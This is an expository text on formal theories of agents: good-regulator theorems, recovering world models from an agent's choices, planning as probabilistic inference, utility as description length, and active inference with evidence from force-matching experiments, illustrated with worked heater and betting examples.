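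The integrator meets all four assumptions because, once the room has settled, a loss of 1 always goes with a room at 20 and a total of 1. Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless consider the last two assumptions strong and find the fourth hard to justify in practice. If random draughts keep disturbing the room, a controller that holds the temperature within a margin around 20 must continue reacting to it, which violates the third assumption.

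The same paper connects this kind of model to filtering. The map can be read backwards to give a set of environment states for each controller state, and an observer can treat this set as what the controller considers possible. A belief is then a set of possible states, without probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change like those of a filter that ignores its observations. An integrator total of 1 corresponds to the belief that the loss is 1, and no reading changes that belief. The theorem does not cover the step that looks most like learning, when an error raised the total from 0 to 1, because the room had not yet settled.

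### Beliefs for a heater

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that does not need the strong assumptions. The agent may observe only part of its surroundings and may keep reacting to them indefinitely. The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and a belief is again a set of possible states.

In a simple example, a room warms by 1 degree per step while its heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step while the heater is off. After each step, a reading of 19 or below switches the heater on, and a reading of 20 or above switches it off. The good set contains every combination of heater state and room temperature that counts as success. Here, those are the four combinations in which the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.

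Two of the four states lead straight out of the good set. If the heater is off at 19, the room falls to 18, and if it is on at 20, the room rises to 21. The other two states lead to each other. When the heater is on at 19, the room warms to 20 and the heater switches off. When it is off at 20, the room cools to 19 and the heater switches on. The set {(on, 19), (off, 20)} is therefore a regulating set, a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. In the paper's terms, an agent is a good regulator if it has such a set.

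An observer can now attribute beliefs and goals to the heater. The belief map gives the temperatures that the regulating set pairs with each state of the heater, so the heater believes the room is at 19 when it is on and at 20 when it is off. The normative map does the same with the good set, so in either state the heater wants the room to be at 19 or 20. The beliefs also update correctly. When the heater is on, it believes the room is at 19 and that a step of heating will bring it to 20. The reading of 20 then switches the heater off, and it then believes the room is at 20. These beliefs are all true as long as the system stays in the regulating set.

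Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its beliefs update consistently, it has at least one state in which it considers something possible, and it wants everything it considers possible. Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with its actual surroundings as the model.

The proof is short because the two definitions describe the same sets in different ways. A regulating set is closed, so every combination in it leads to another one in it. For the heater, this means every temperature it considers possible leads to one it will consider possible after the next reading, and consistent updating requires only that. The heater's beliefs may be vaguer than the evidence allows, because the definition lets an agent forget. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when every temperature the heater considers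 possible is one it wants.

The belief and the goal are separate here, and the heater does not need a false belief to act. If the observer widens the good set to include 18 and 21, the heater's goal changes but its beliefs can stay the same. However, the agent never believes that its goal is unmet. The theory covers staying in the good set but not reaching it. If the room is at 15 and the heater is warming it, the observer has to say that the heater believes the room is at 19. This is odd for a theory of goals, since most people would say that a goal matters most when it is unmet.

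The good set can also concern the agent itself, such as a range of body temperatures, like one of Ashby's essential variables. Even then, the theorem attributes to the agent a model of its surroundings. The free energy principle makes a related claim about systems that persist, and some versions of it use a similar map from internal states to beliefs, but Virgo and colleagues do not know whether there is a precise connection.

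### The doorstop and the observer

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and no sensors but is a good regulator if the door stays open. An observer can therefore interpret it as having possibly elaborate beliefs about the door and everything that might move it, but these beliefs never change because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. They think many systems of interest lie in between. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that the designer of a regulator should always start by building a model.

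In all of these cases, the observer decides where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as good, and which regulating set to use if there are several. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The choice is not arbitrary, though. For example, nobody could consistently say that the heater believes 20 when it is on and 21 when it is off. A room at 21 cools to 20, and that reading leaves the heater off, so under this interpretation the heater would still believe 21.

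Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent is stricter in one way, because the machine's actions must be optimal for some reward function, while the heater's only had to keep the room within limits. But the definition still admits trivial cases. If the observer assigns the same reward to everything, every action is optimal, and if the hidden state has only one possible value, the beliefs are trivial too. The threshold of 0.1188 in their worked example is also consistent with more than one table of rewards, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change it.

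We can tell little about how much an agent knows from a single task, even if it performs the task perfectly. A doorstop could do its job in very complicated surroundings without keeping track of any of them.

### Extracting a model from choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove that if an agent can pursue many goals, an outsider can work out how its surroundings behave from its choices. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their method covers the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and the goals it serves.

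The theorem assumes that the surroundings have finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it has at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal may require it to reach some state eventually, or to bring something about at the next step, and goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem requires nothing else of the agent, so the agent's preferences need not satisfy axioms like Savage's.

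The extraction works by offering the agent two incompatible alternatives. Suppose the heater's boost setting takes the room from 18 to 20 degrees with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at 18. The agent's behaviour depends on this probability, but the outsider doesn't know it. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. It can begin with action A, after which at most k of the next ten boosts from 18 must succeed, or with action B, after which more than k must succeed. The agent can always get the room back to 18 for another boost because every state is reachable. Its first action shows which alternative it is aiming for.

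The probability of at most 6 successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most 7 is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore begins with B when k is 6 or less and with A when k is 7 or more, and the outsider estimates the probability as 0.7. If the agent only has to do half as well as the best possible, it may switch to A when k is 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The outsider repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

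Writing P for the true probability of a transition and P̂ for the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. If it achieves only 10 per cent at the same depth, the error can reach 0.2, but the limit falls to 0.02 for goals up to depth 10,001. For a rare transition, with a true probability of 0.01, the error limit for the 90 per cent agent at depth 101 is 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about the transition.

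*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a simpler set of goals also works. The outsider lets the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the success probability is 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (0.343) to a single failure (0.3), but prefers a single failure to four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the original bound.

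An agent's choices reveal far less when its goals concern only the next step. If it prefers one heater setting to another, we can infer that the preferred setting is more likely to reach 20 degrees immediately, but not how likely, because the agent would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals gives no useful information about the size of a transition probability. A world model becomes necessary, in their sense, when goals have several steps.

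The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them competent at deeper goals. At every depth tested, they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem. Each result was an average over ten retrained agents. These results are encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small.

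### How much the agent has to know

Requiring an agent to do reasonably well on every goal is demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an agent that falls short of the optimum cannot meet this requirement with any failure rate below 1, at least if its actions are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the goal. One possible reason is that small shortfalls compound. If an agent succeeds at some step 90 per cent as often as it could, and a goal requires the step 50 times, its overall success rate is about 0.5 per cent of the best possible. The paper also shows that good performance on a subset of goals involving one transition is enough to certify the agent's model of that transition. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of the heater and a poor one of the windows. Richens and colleagues' proof likewise needs only a small number of the goals they allow.

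The theorem also differs from Savage's, which derives beliefs from a person's preferences. Those beliefs need not be accurate, and Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts at random. Their method recovers the true transition probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds. If one assumes instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

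Cifuentes extends the theorem, in a weaker form, to agents that randomise, provided that they always do more than half as well as the best possible. An agent that only has to do half as well could toss a coin to choose between every pair of alternatives, so its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the full state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent picks A or B and then acts at random, which eventually produces as many boosts from 18 as the goal requires. The agent has unlimited time and doesn't need to notice whether it has succeeded, because the goal concerns the actual temperature, not the readings. It only needs to know the probability that decides its first choice. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and he notes that an agent whose goals concerned only its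 observations would not need to know the underlying world.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information in a world model. Their proof does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. In principle, the agent could be a table that lists an action for each combination of history and goal. An outsider could recover the transition probabilities from the table, even though no part of the agent makes a forecast.

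## Choosing actions by probabilistic inference

Richens and colleagues recovered a model of the surroundings from an agent's choices. Other researchers have tried to do the reverse, deriving the choices from the model using only the rules of probability. The agent supposes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions probably led there. If this works, the agent can choose actions with the same calculation it uses to turn a thermometer reading into a belief, and it needs no separate rule of choice.

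Todorov's *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing* gives the example of someone who wants to grasp a coffee cup within a second. The person assumes that the second has passed and their fingers are around the cup, then infers which muscle commands during that second would explain this outcome. They carry out the first command and repeat the inference from the new position.

*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) formalizes the idea by treating actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. Planning means computing the posterior distribution over actions, given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and will reach 20 in the next step with probability 0.1 if the heater is off, 0.3 if it is on low and 0.6 if it is on high. If the three settings have equal prior probabilities, then by Bayes' rule their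 posterior probabilities, given that the room reaches 20, are also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the agent picks the high setting.

A prior over actions works like a preference among them. If the heater is usually off, so that off has a prior of 0.8 and the other two settings have 0.1 each, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.06. The most probable explanation of a warm room is then that it warmed up by itself, so the agent leaves the heater off.

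Todorov makes good use of this. Suppose two muscles are equally effective at moving a joint, and a task needs a combined pull of 2. Infinitely many pairs of pulls add up to 2. A controller that minimises half the squared error in the total, plus a twentieth of each muscle's squared pull, sets each pull to about 0.95. To solve the problem by inference instead, we give each pull a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10, and treat the 2 as a measurement of the total with an error variance of 1. The most probable pulls are also about 0.95 each. The answers match because costs again correspond to negative logarithms of probabilities, so the prior stands for the cost of effort.

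Todorov objects that Attias's method has to consider every combination of states and actions, which is far too many for a moving body. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, add that the method requires the total time to be set in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions does not always have the highest expected reward.

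### Changing the odds at a price

Todorov's own method infers only the states and defines an action as the transition from one state to the next. The Dutch physicist Bert Kappen developed a closely related approach called KL control. The agent directly chooses a probability distribution over next states. Its total penalty is the usual penalty for the state it ends up in, plus the KL divergence of its chosen distribution from the one that would result if it did nothing.

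Suppose an unheated room will be at 20 degrees with probability 0.25 and at 18 with probability 0.75, and that being at 18 carries a penalty of 2. If the agent does nothing, the expected penalty is 1.5. The agent minimizes the total penalty by raising the probability of 20 degrees to 0.71. The penalty for control is then 0.47 (using natural logarithms) and the expected penalty for temperature is 0.58, for a total of 1.05.

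Bayes' rule gives the same 0.71. The prior is the behaviour of the unheated room, and the likelihood of each temperature is e to the power of minus its cost, so the products are 0.25 × 1 and 0.75 × 0.135. Over many steps, this also makes the calculation easier. If z(x) is e to the power of minus the lowest expected total cost from state x, then

z(x) = exp(−cost(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

where p describes the uncontrolled room. Unlike Bellman's equation, this has no minimum over actions, so it is linear and ordinary linear algebra can solve it.

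In KL control, then, choosing an action is a kind of inference. But the agent must be able to change the probabilities of outcomes however it likes, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the probabilities without control. This assumption may be reasonable for pushing a limb that also moves at random, but it doesn't fit a gambler, who cannot make the dice more favourable.

### A variable for success

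The computer scientist Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought these methods together in a tutorial that became a standard reference. For each time step he adds a variable that records whether the step was a success, with

p(success | x, u) = exp(reward(x, u))

where x is the state and u the action. A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must not exceed 0. We can arrange this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them, or simply use the exponentials as weights, since only their ratios matter. Given success at every step, the probability of a whole course of events is proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward.

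The agent doesn't have to list every course of events. It can work backwards, computing the probability β that all the remaining steps succeed:

β(x, u) = exp(reward(x, u)) Σ p(x′ | x, u) β(x′)

β(x) = Σ p(u) β(x, u)

p(u | x, success) = p(u) β(x, u)/β(x)

Here p(u) is the prior over actions, which Levine takes to be uniform because any other prior can be absorbed into the reward. The β's are called backward messages, and β is 1 after the last step. The last line is the agent's policy.

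A room is at 18 degrees, and its heater adds exactly 1 degree per step when it is on. The agent has two steps, and its reward depends only on the final temperature: 0 for 20 degrees, −1 for 19 and −4 for 18. From 19 degrees, the last step succeeds with probability 1 if the heater is on and e⁻¹ = 0.37 if it is off, so β(19) is their average, 0.68. From 18 degrees, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.02, so β(18) is 0.19. Switching the heater on at the first step leads to 19 degrees and leaving it off leads to 18, so the posterior probability of switching it on is 0.68/(0.68 + 0.19), or 78 per cent.

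The logarithm of β acts as a value function, which gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each state. If V(x) = log β(x) and Q(x, u) = log β(x, u), and each action has a single possible result, then Q(x, u) = reward(x, u) + V(x′), as in Bellman's equation. But V is a soft maximum of the Q's instead of the ordinary maximum. It is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, up to a constant from the prior. The soft maximum of 1 and 0 is 1.31, and that of 10 and 0 is 10.00005.

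Levine shows that when the results of actions are certain, the posterior policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices. The agent therefore gives up some reward to keep its behaviour varied, which is why it switches the heater on only 78 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes it almost certain to switch the heater on, and in the limit of very large rewards the method gives the ordinary optimal plan.

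### Inferring good luck

A more serious problem is that, when results are uncertain, the agent can favour an act with a lower average reward. Suppose a safe act gives a reward of 1, and a risky act gives 3 or −3 with equal chance, for an average of 0. The weight of the safe act is e¹ = 2.72. The weight of the risky act is the average of e³ = 20.09 and e⁻³ = 0.05, which is 10.07. With equal priors, the agent takes the risky act with probability 10.07/12.79, or 79 per cent.

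Here Bayes' rule correctly gives the probability that the agent took each act, given that things turned out well. But conditioning on success raises the probability of good luck as well as of good actions. Given success and the risky act, the probability that the bet paid 3 is 99.75 per cent, although its real probability is 50 per cent. Similarly, even if most people who became millionaires overnight had bought a lottery ticket, that would be a poor reason to buy one.

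Levine explains the error by saying that the agent in effect assumes it can control the probabilities of outcomes as well as its own actions, and incurs a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. KL control involves the same trade-off, but here the agent cannot influence the probabilities. Under the probabilities it assumes, the risky act has an expected reward of 2.99 and the penalty is 0.68. The difference, 2.31, is the natural logarithm of 10.07.

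Losses hardly affect this calculation, because the exponential of a large loss is close to zero. If a bet pays 10 one time in a thousand and loses 100 the rest of the time, its weight is still 22, and the agent prefers it to the safe act 89 per cent of the time. The error disappears when each action has only one possible result, because the agent then can't infer that it will be lucky.

### Holding the chances fixed

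Levine's remedy uses variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is hard to compute. One picks a family of simpler distributions and finds the member closest to the true posterior, as measured by KL divergence. Here the family contains only distributions in which the world follows its real chances, and the agent is free to vary nothing but its policy. The value of an action becomes

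Q(x, u) = reward(x, u) + Σ p(x′ | x, u) V(x′)

where the naive version has log Σ p(x′ | x, u) exp(V(x′)) as its second term. The agent now averages the values themselves, so a large loss counts in full. In the example, the risky act has an average value of 0 and a weight of e⁰ = 1, against 2.72 for the safe act, which the agent therefore takes 73 per cent of the time.

This solves the practical problem, but it weakens the claim that choosing is just inference. Ordinary variational inference uses a simpler family because computing power is limited, and a wider family gives a better answer. Here, widening the family to include the exact posterior brings the gambling back. On the measure that variational inference tries to maximise, the exact posterior scores 1.86 and the corrected policy only 0.62. A statistician would call the difference an approximation error, but the agent is better off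 with the corrected policy. The joint distribution over states, actions and success doesn't specify which parts the agent controls, so someone has to supply that information when choosing the family. Levine himself finds this departure from the ordinary framework of probabilistic models somewhat unsatisfying. Whether an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts at all is a separate question.

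The corrected agent still values variety for its own sake. If the model lists placing the same bet with each of four pens as four separate acts, their weights add up to 4, against 2.72 for not betting, and the agent bets 60 per cent of the time. A prior that divides the probability of betting among the pens would fix this, but it would have to reflect which differences between acts matter.

Some theories go further and make variety the only goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no reward function and tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. Such an agent avoids dying because a dead agent can no longer vary its actions or states, and in simulations it can appear to pursue goals. Kiefer argues that this depends on a survival instinct built into how the model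 divides the system into actions and states, which would mean that the model's structure supplies the goal.

Toussaint and Storkey avoid the exponential by rescaling the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and using it as the probability of success. The safe act then succeeds with probability 0.67 and the risky act with probability 0.5. To handle rewards at many different times, they imagine a process that stops at a random moment and can succeed only then. If it has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, the probability of success is a tenth of the expected total reward, with each step's reward counting 10 per cent less than the one before. The policy that makes success most probable therefore also has the highest expected reward.

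Conditioning on success once gives the safe act a probability of only 57 per cent. Toussaint and Storkey use the posterior as the new policy and condition again. Each round multiplies the odds of the safe act by 4/3, so after ten rounds its probability is 95 per cent. A faster version of their update goes straight to the best act. Repeated conditioning fits the policy to the assumption of success, much as a statistician fits a model's parameters to data. With exact calculations, the method is effectively equivalent to policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In a maze of 100 by 100 squares where one move in five went astray, it found the same policy as the standard methods wherever the agent was likely to go. It needed less computation, mainly because it used its knowledge of the starting point to ignore irrelevant squares, and Toussaint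 and Storkey say the standard methods could probably do something similar.

These corrections all assume that the true probabilities are known. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a shortcoming in Levine's approach when agents have to learn to control an unknown system, and presents another algorithm, K-learning, as a modification that treats the statistical problem properly. The heater of unknown strength illustrates why learning might cause trouble. An agent that fixes the probabilities at its current best guess treats the heater's strength as if it were drawn at random again at every step, so it has no reason to test the heater before the window opens.

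### Planning as its own type of inference

Researchers use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) show in *What type of inference is planning?* that the usual types of inference all maximise the average log weight of a course of events plus an entropy term, and differ only in the entropy term. This term is the full entropy in marginal inference, which sums over all the possibilities as in Levine's backward messages, and zero in a search for the single most probable course of events. For planning, they derive a different term, which counts uncertainty about what will happen after each action but not about what the agent will do in each state.

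Suppose door A leads to a room with ten buttons, one of which always opens the safe while the others never do. Door B leads to ten buttons that each open it half the time. Marginal inference averages over the later choice of button, so it gives door A a weight of 0.1 and door B a weight of 0.5. An agent that knows which button works should take door A, and planning inference chooses it because it uses the best later action instead of the average. A third type of inference, marginal MAP, averages over random outcomes but considers only fixed sequences of actions, so it leaves out what an agent can gain by reacting to events.

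Planning inference can still be too optimistic. It maximises (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)], where λ is a positive number that sets the appetite for risk. With λ = 1 the weights in the betting example are again 2.72 and 10.07, and the agent now takes the risky act every time. An equivalent way to write what it maximises is

(average reward at the imagined chances) − (1/λ) × (KL divergence of the imagined chances from the true ones)

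so 1/λ is the price of imaginary luck. With λ = 0.1, the agent imagines a 65 per cent chance of winning, and the bet is worth 0.44. Once λ is below about 0.24, the safe act wins. As λ approaches 0, luck becomes infinitely expensive, the imagined chances equal the true ones, and the agent maximises expected reward.

In that limit the entropy term disappears and the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that operations researchers already used for planning. The remaining rule is to maximise an expectation, as in decision theory. Planning is thus a type of inference if "inference" covers any problem in this family. But Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found the right member by starting from the best policy and working out which entropy term leads to it, so they assumed the rule of choice from the start.

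The practical gain is easier to defend, because algorithms for inference carry over to planning. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapted belief propagation, in which the parts of a model exchange messages until their probabilities agree, to problems with too many states to list. They tested it on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When the world was highly unpredictable, their approximate method chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference. Exact versions of the older types did better in nearly deterministic problems. The theory predicts this, because the types that search for a single best course of events or sequence of actions agree with planning in such problems, so only the quality of the approximation matters. The method was also tested on six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition. It clearly beat an advanced method based on fixed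 sequences in the two sets that involved much chance, and was competitive in the other four.

They also built a problem in which the agent could give up reward to change its surroundings so that it had less need to react to events. Their method kept the need to react at its maximum and earned the full reward of 1. The method based on fixed sequences gave up reward to reduce that need and earned only 0.33. It replanned after every step, but each new plan assumed the agent could not react later.

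### Utility as code length

A different way of writing a goal as a probability distribution avoids the optimism error. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) starts from the fact that the best code for a model describes each outcome in a number of bits equal to its surprise, so probable outcomes have short descriptions. Wentworth's first model, M₁, gives the probabilities of outcomes after each action. The second, M₂, represents the goal, and its code gives desirable outcomes short descriptions.

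M₂ is a goal prior, which we can build from any utility function U over finitely many outcomes in the usual way:

P(outcome | M₂) = exp(αU(outcome))/Z

where α is any positive number and Z is the sum of the exponentials, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The description length of an outcome, in natural units, is then log Z − αU(outcome). We average this over the outcomes that M₁ predicts for an action. Since log Z is the same for every action, the action with the shortest expected description is the one with the highest expected utility.

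With α = 1, the payoffs of 3, 1 and −3 have goal probabilities of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, so they take 0.19, 3.07 and 8.84 bits to describe. The safe act's outcome always takes 3.07 bits and the risky act's takes 4.51 on average, so the agent chooses the safe act. Naive conditioning uses the same exponentials but compares the average probabilities of the outcomes under M₂. These are 0.44 for the risky act and 0.12 for the safe one, so it favours the risky act. When the probabilities are averaged before taking the logarithm, a good outcome can keep the average high however improbable the bad one is. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a very improbable outcome a large penalty.

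Wentworth also splits the expected description length into two parts, the entropy of the outcome and the KL divergence of M₁ from M₂. Minimising the total amounts to making the world resemble the goal model only if the entropy is the same for every action. With the goal prior of 0.9 on 20 degrees and 0.1 on 18, an action that leaves the room at 18 degrees one time in ten, and at 20 otherwise, has a divergence of zero. An action that guarantees 20 degrees has a divergence of 0.15 bits. Expected utility still favours the guarantee, because its expected description length is 0.15 bits, compared with 0.47 for the other action.

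Wentworth makes the entropies equal by adding the source of the randomness to the description. Suppose a ten-sided die, rolled whichever action the agent takes, decides whether the room goes cold. If M₂ treats all ten faces as equally likely, the divergences become 0.47 and 0.15 bits, and the agent chooses the guarantee. Making the world resemble M₂ now also requires keeping the temperature independent of the die.

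The equivalence holds for every utility function on a finite set of outcomes, so it doesn't constrain what an agent wants. It doesn't fix α either, because rescaling the utilities doesn't change any choices. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum of the exponentials may be infinite. For example, if utility is the number of paperclips and there is no upper limit, M₂ is not a proper distribution, and only differences between description lengths make sense. The result also doesn't specify whether M₁ should depend on the action through ordinary conditioning or through a causal intervention, which can lead to different choices.

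The agent also does not need to contain either model. In reply to a reader's comment, Wentworth explained that M₁ belongs to an observer and M₂ describes what the world is moving toward. He hoped to show separately that a system that steers the world well must have its own model. The equivalence expresses goals and predictions in the same units but, like any translation of utilities into a goal prior, does not derive goals from prediction.

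Active inference uses the same average of logarithms as part of its score for policies. Kiefer describes the theory as planning by inference, in which agents reason backward from preferred outcomes to the policies most likely to bring them about. In his equations, however, the agent first scores each policy, then uses the scores to set the prior over policies for its inference. If we ignore the part of the score that rewards information, the safe act scores 1 more than the risky act and gets a prior probability of 73 per cent, the same as with Levine's correction. The agent therefore weighs good luck against bad when it computes the prior, before it infers anything about which policy to follow.

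## Active inference: acting to make predictions true

In active inference, a theory that the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the 2000s onwards, an agent expects to succeed and acts to bring its observations into line with its expectations. An agent that plans by inference only supposes that it has succeeded, then works out which actions would explain the success. In active inference, perception and action both reduce the same quantity, variational free energy, so the theory has no separate cost function or controller.

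### One quantity for belief and action

The agent starts from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over states and observations. For the heated room, suppose the model gives the temperature x a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 1. Given x, the thermometer reading y is normal with mean x and variance 1. The theory uses precision, the inverse of variance, so both precisions are 1. The distribution over x is a goal prior, and its mean, 20, is the agent's goal.

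The agent has to keep its observations from being surprising under this model. Computing the surprise, −log p(y), means summing over every state that could have produced the reading. That is easy for one room but not for a brain, so the theory uses a bound that is easier to compute. If q is the agent's belief about x, the variational free energy is the average under q of

log q(x) − log p(x, y)

Because p(x, y) equals p(x | y) times p(y), this average is the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior, plus the surprise of the reading. A KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when the belief q is exactly what Bayes' rule gives.

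Now let q be normal with mean μ. The negative logarithm of a normal distribution is half a squared distance times the precision, plus a constant. Averaging over q adds terms that depend on the belief's variance, but the best variance is 1/2 whatever the reading, so these terms are constant too. What remains is

F = ½π(y − μ)² + ½ρ(μ − 20)² + constant

where π is the precision of the reading, ρ is the precision of the goal prior, and the constant is 1.27 when both are 1. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, give the same sum of weighted squared errors for linear systems with many variables.

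Suppose the thermometer shows 16 and the agent starts out believing the temperature is 20, so F is 9.27. By revising its belief, the agent can lower F to a minimum of 5.27 at 18, halfway between the reading and the prior. This minimum is the surprise of the reading. To lower F further, the agent has to change the reading. The slope of F with respect to y is π(y − μ), which is negative when the belief is 18, so raising the reading lowers F. If the heater adds as much heat as the slope indicates, the thermometer is in fact exact and the room loses no heat, the steps are as follows.

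| Reading | Belief | Heat added | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 2 | 5.27 |
| 18 | 19 | 1 | 2.27 |
| 19 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 19.5 | 19.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

The room's temperature approaches 20 because the agent predicted that it would and acted to make the prediction true. Perception supports this action. *Active Inference and Functional Parametrisation* suggests that one could regard perception as merely a way to get a tight bound on the quantity that the agent improves by acting.

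The more firmly the agent holds the prediction, the harder it works to make it true. If the goal prior has a precision of 9, a reading of 16 degrees moves the belief only to 19.6, and the heater adds 3.6 degrees. If the precision is 1/9, the belief drops to 16.4 and the heater adds only 0.4 degrees, because the agent has mostly accepted that the room is cold. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent holds too firmly for the evidence to revise fully.

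The drawback is that the agent misjudges the cold. Suppose the heater is broken and the room has been at 16 all week. A Kalman filter with an accurate model would have settled near 16 after a few readings, but this agent applies the same goal prior at every step and still believes 18. That estimate would be reasonable if the room really averaged 20 and the thermometer were that inexact. Turning the dial to 22 would raise the agent's belief about the present temperature to 19, although nothing in the room has changed.

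### Movements as predictions

In an animal, reflexes do the heater's job by contracting a muscle until the feedback matches a set point. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) treats that set point as a prediction sent down from the brain. Powers had arranged his loops in much the same way, with higher loops setting reference values for lower ones. His reference values were only targets, whereas the prediction in active inference is also the brain's current estimate of where the arm is.

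Reflexes can't meet many of an animal's needs. Food raises blood glucose only minutes or hours after the animal eats it, so an animal that waited for an error in its blood glucose before correcting it would often be too late. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the animal forecasts, unlike a plain feedback controller. In their account, it learns a model linking events it can control quickly, such as having a burger in its mouth, to the later change in its blood glucose. It can then predict that it is eating, notice that it isn't, and act on that error instead of the one in its blood glucose.

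### Why moving might require ignoring the evidence

If the brain predicts movement in a resting arm, the sensory evidence that the arm isn't moving ought to correct the prediction before the muscles do anything. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, proposed that the brain prevents this by temporarily lowering the precision of sensory evidence during movement. They offered this as an explanation of sensory attenuation, the finding that a touch feels weaker when we produce it ourselves, which may be why people can hardly tickle themselves.

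Their evidence was a set of simulations, with no human participants. The simulated subject could press on itself, and it felt the pressure both through touch and through proprioception, the sense of its own muscles and joints. A force from outside affected only touch. Brown and colleagues gave the subject a prior belief that it was about to press, along with a number that set how far sensory precision would fall during the movement. With this number at 6, the subject pressed as predicted. With the number at 2, it inferred with confidence that nothing was happening and hardly moved. Over a range of settings from 6 down to −4, movement shrank as attenuation decreased, and it was about half its maximum when the prior and the senses had equal precision. (Brown and colleagues place this balance at 2 as well, which fits poorly with the near-paralysis they describe at that setting.)

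Lowering the precision of the reading protects the prediction but weakens the heater's response, and in the heated room the second effect is larger. Let the goal prior have a precision of 1 and the reading a precision of 9. With a reading of 16, the belief is 16.4, only 0.4 above the reading, but the slope of F multiplies this gap by 9, so the heater adds 3.6 degrees. If the precision of the reading falls to 1/9, the gap widens to 3.6 but the heater adds only 0.4. Attenuation helps the room only if the heater still responds at full strength while the reading has little effect on the belief. The anatomy that Brown and colleagues sketch might allow this division, since the reflexes are in the spinal cord and the sensory errors that correct beliefs are higher up. However, their equation for action uses the precision-weighted error. Attenuation did produce movement in their model, which has more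 variables than the room and unfolds over time, but their verbal argument leaves out this trade-off.

### What force-matching experiments found

The standard way to measure attenuation is the force-matching task. A motor presses on a participant's finger, and the participant then reproduces the force, either by pressing on that finger with the other hand or by moving a slider that controls the motor. Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues (2016), in *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences*, analysed results from 322 adults. When participants pressed directly, they exceeded targets of at most 2.5 newtons by an average of 1.20 newtons. With the slider, they exceeded them by only 0.05 newtons. About 98 per cent of participants showed attenuation.

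Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, compared direct and slider presses in 117 people and estimated that a self-made force felt 38 per cent weaker. In earlier data that they reanalysed, the ratio of direct to slider force was 1.45 in young adults and 1.97 in older ones. It was 1.37 in 19 patients with schizophrenia, compared with 1.71 in 19 healthy controls.

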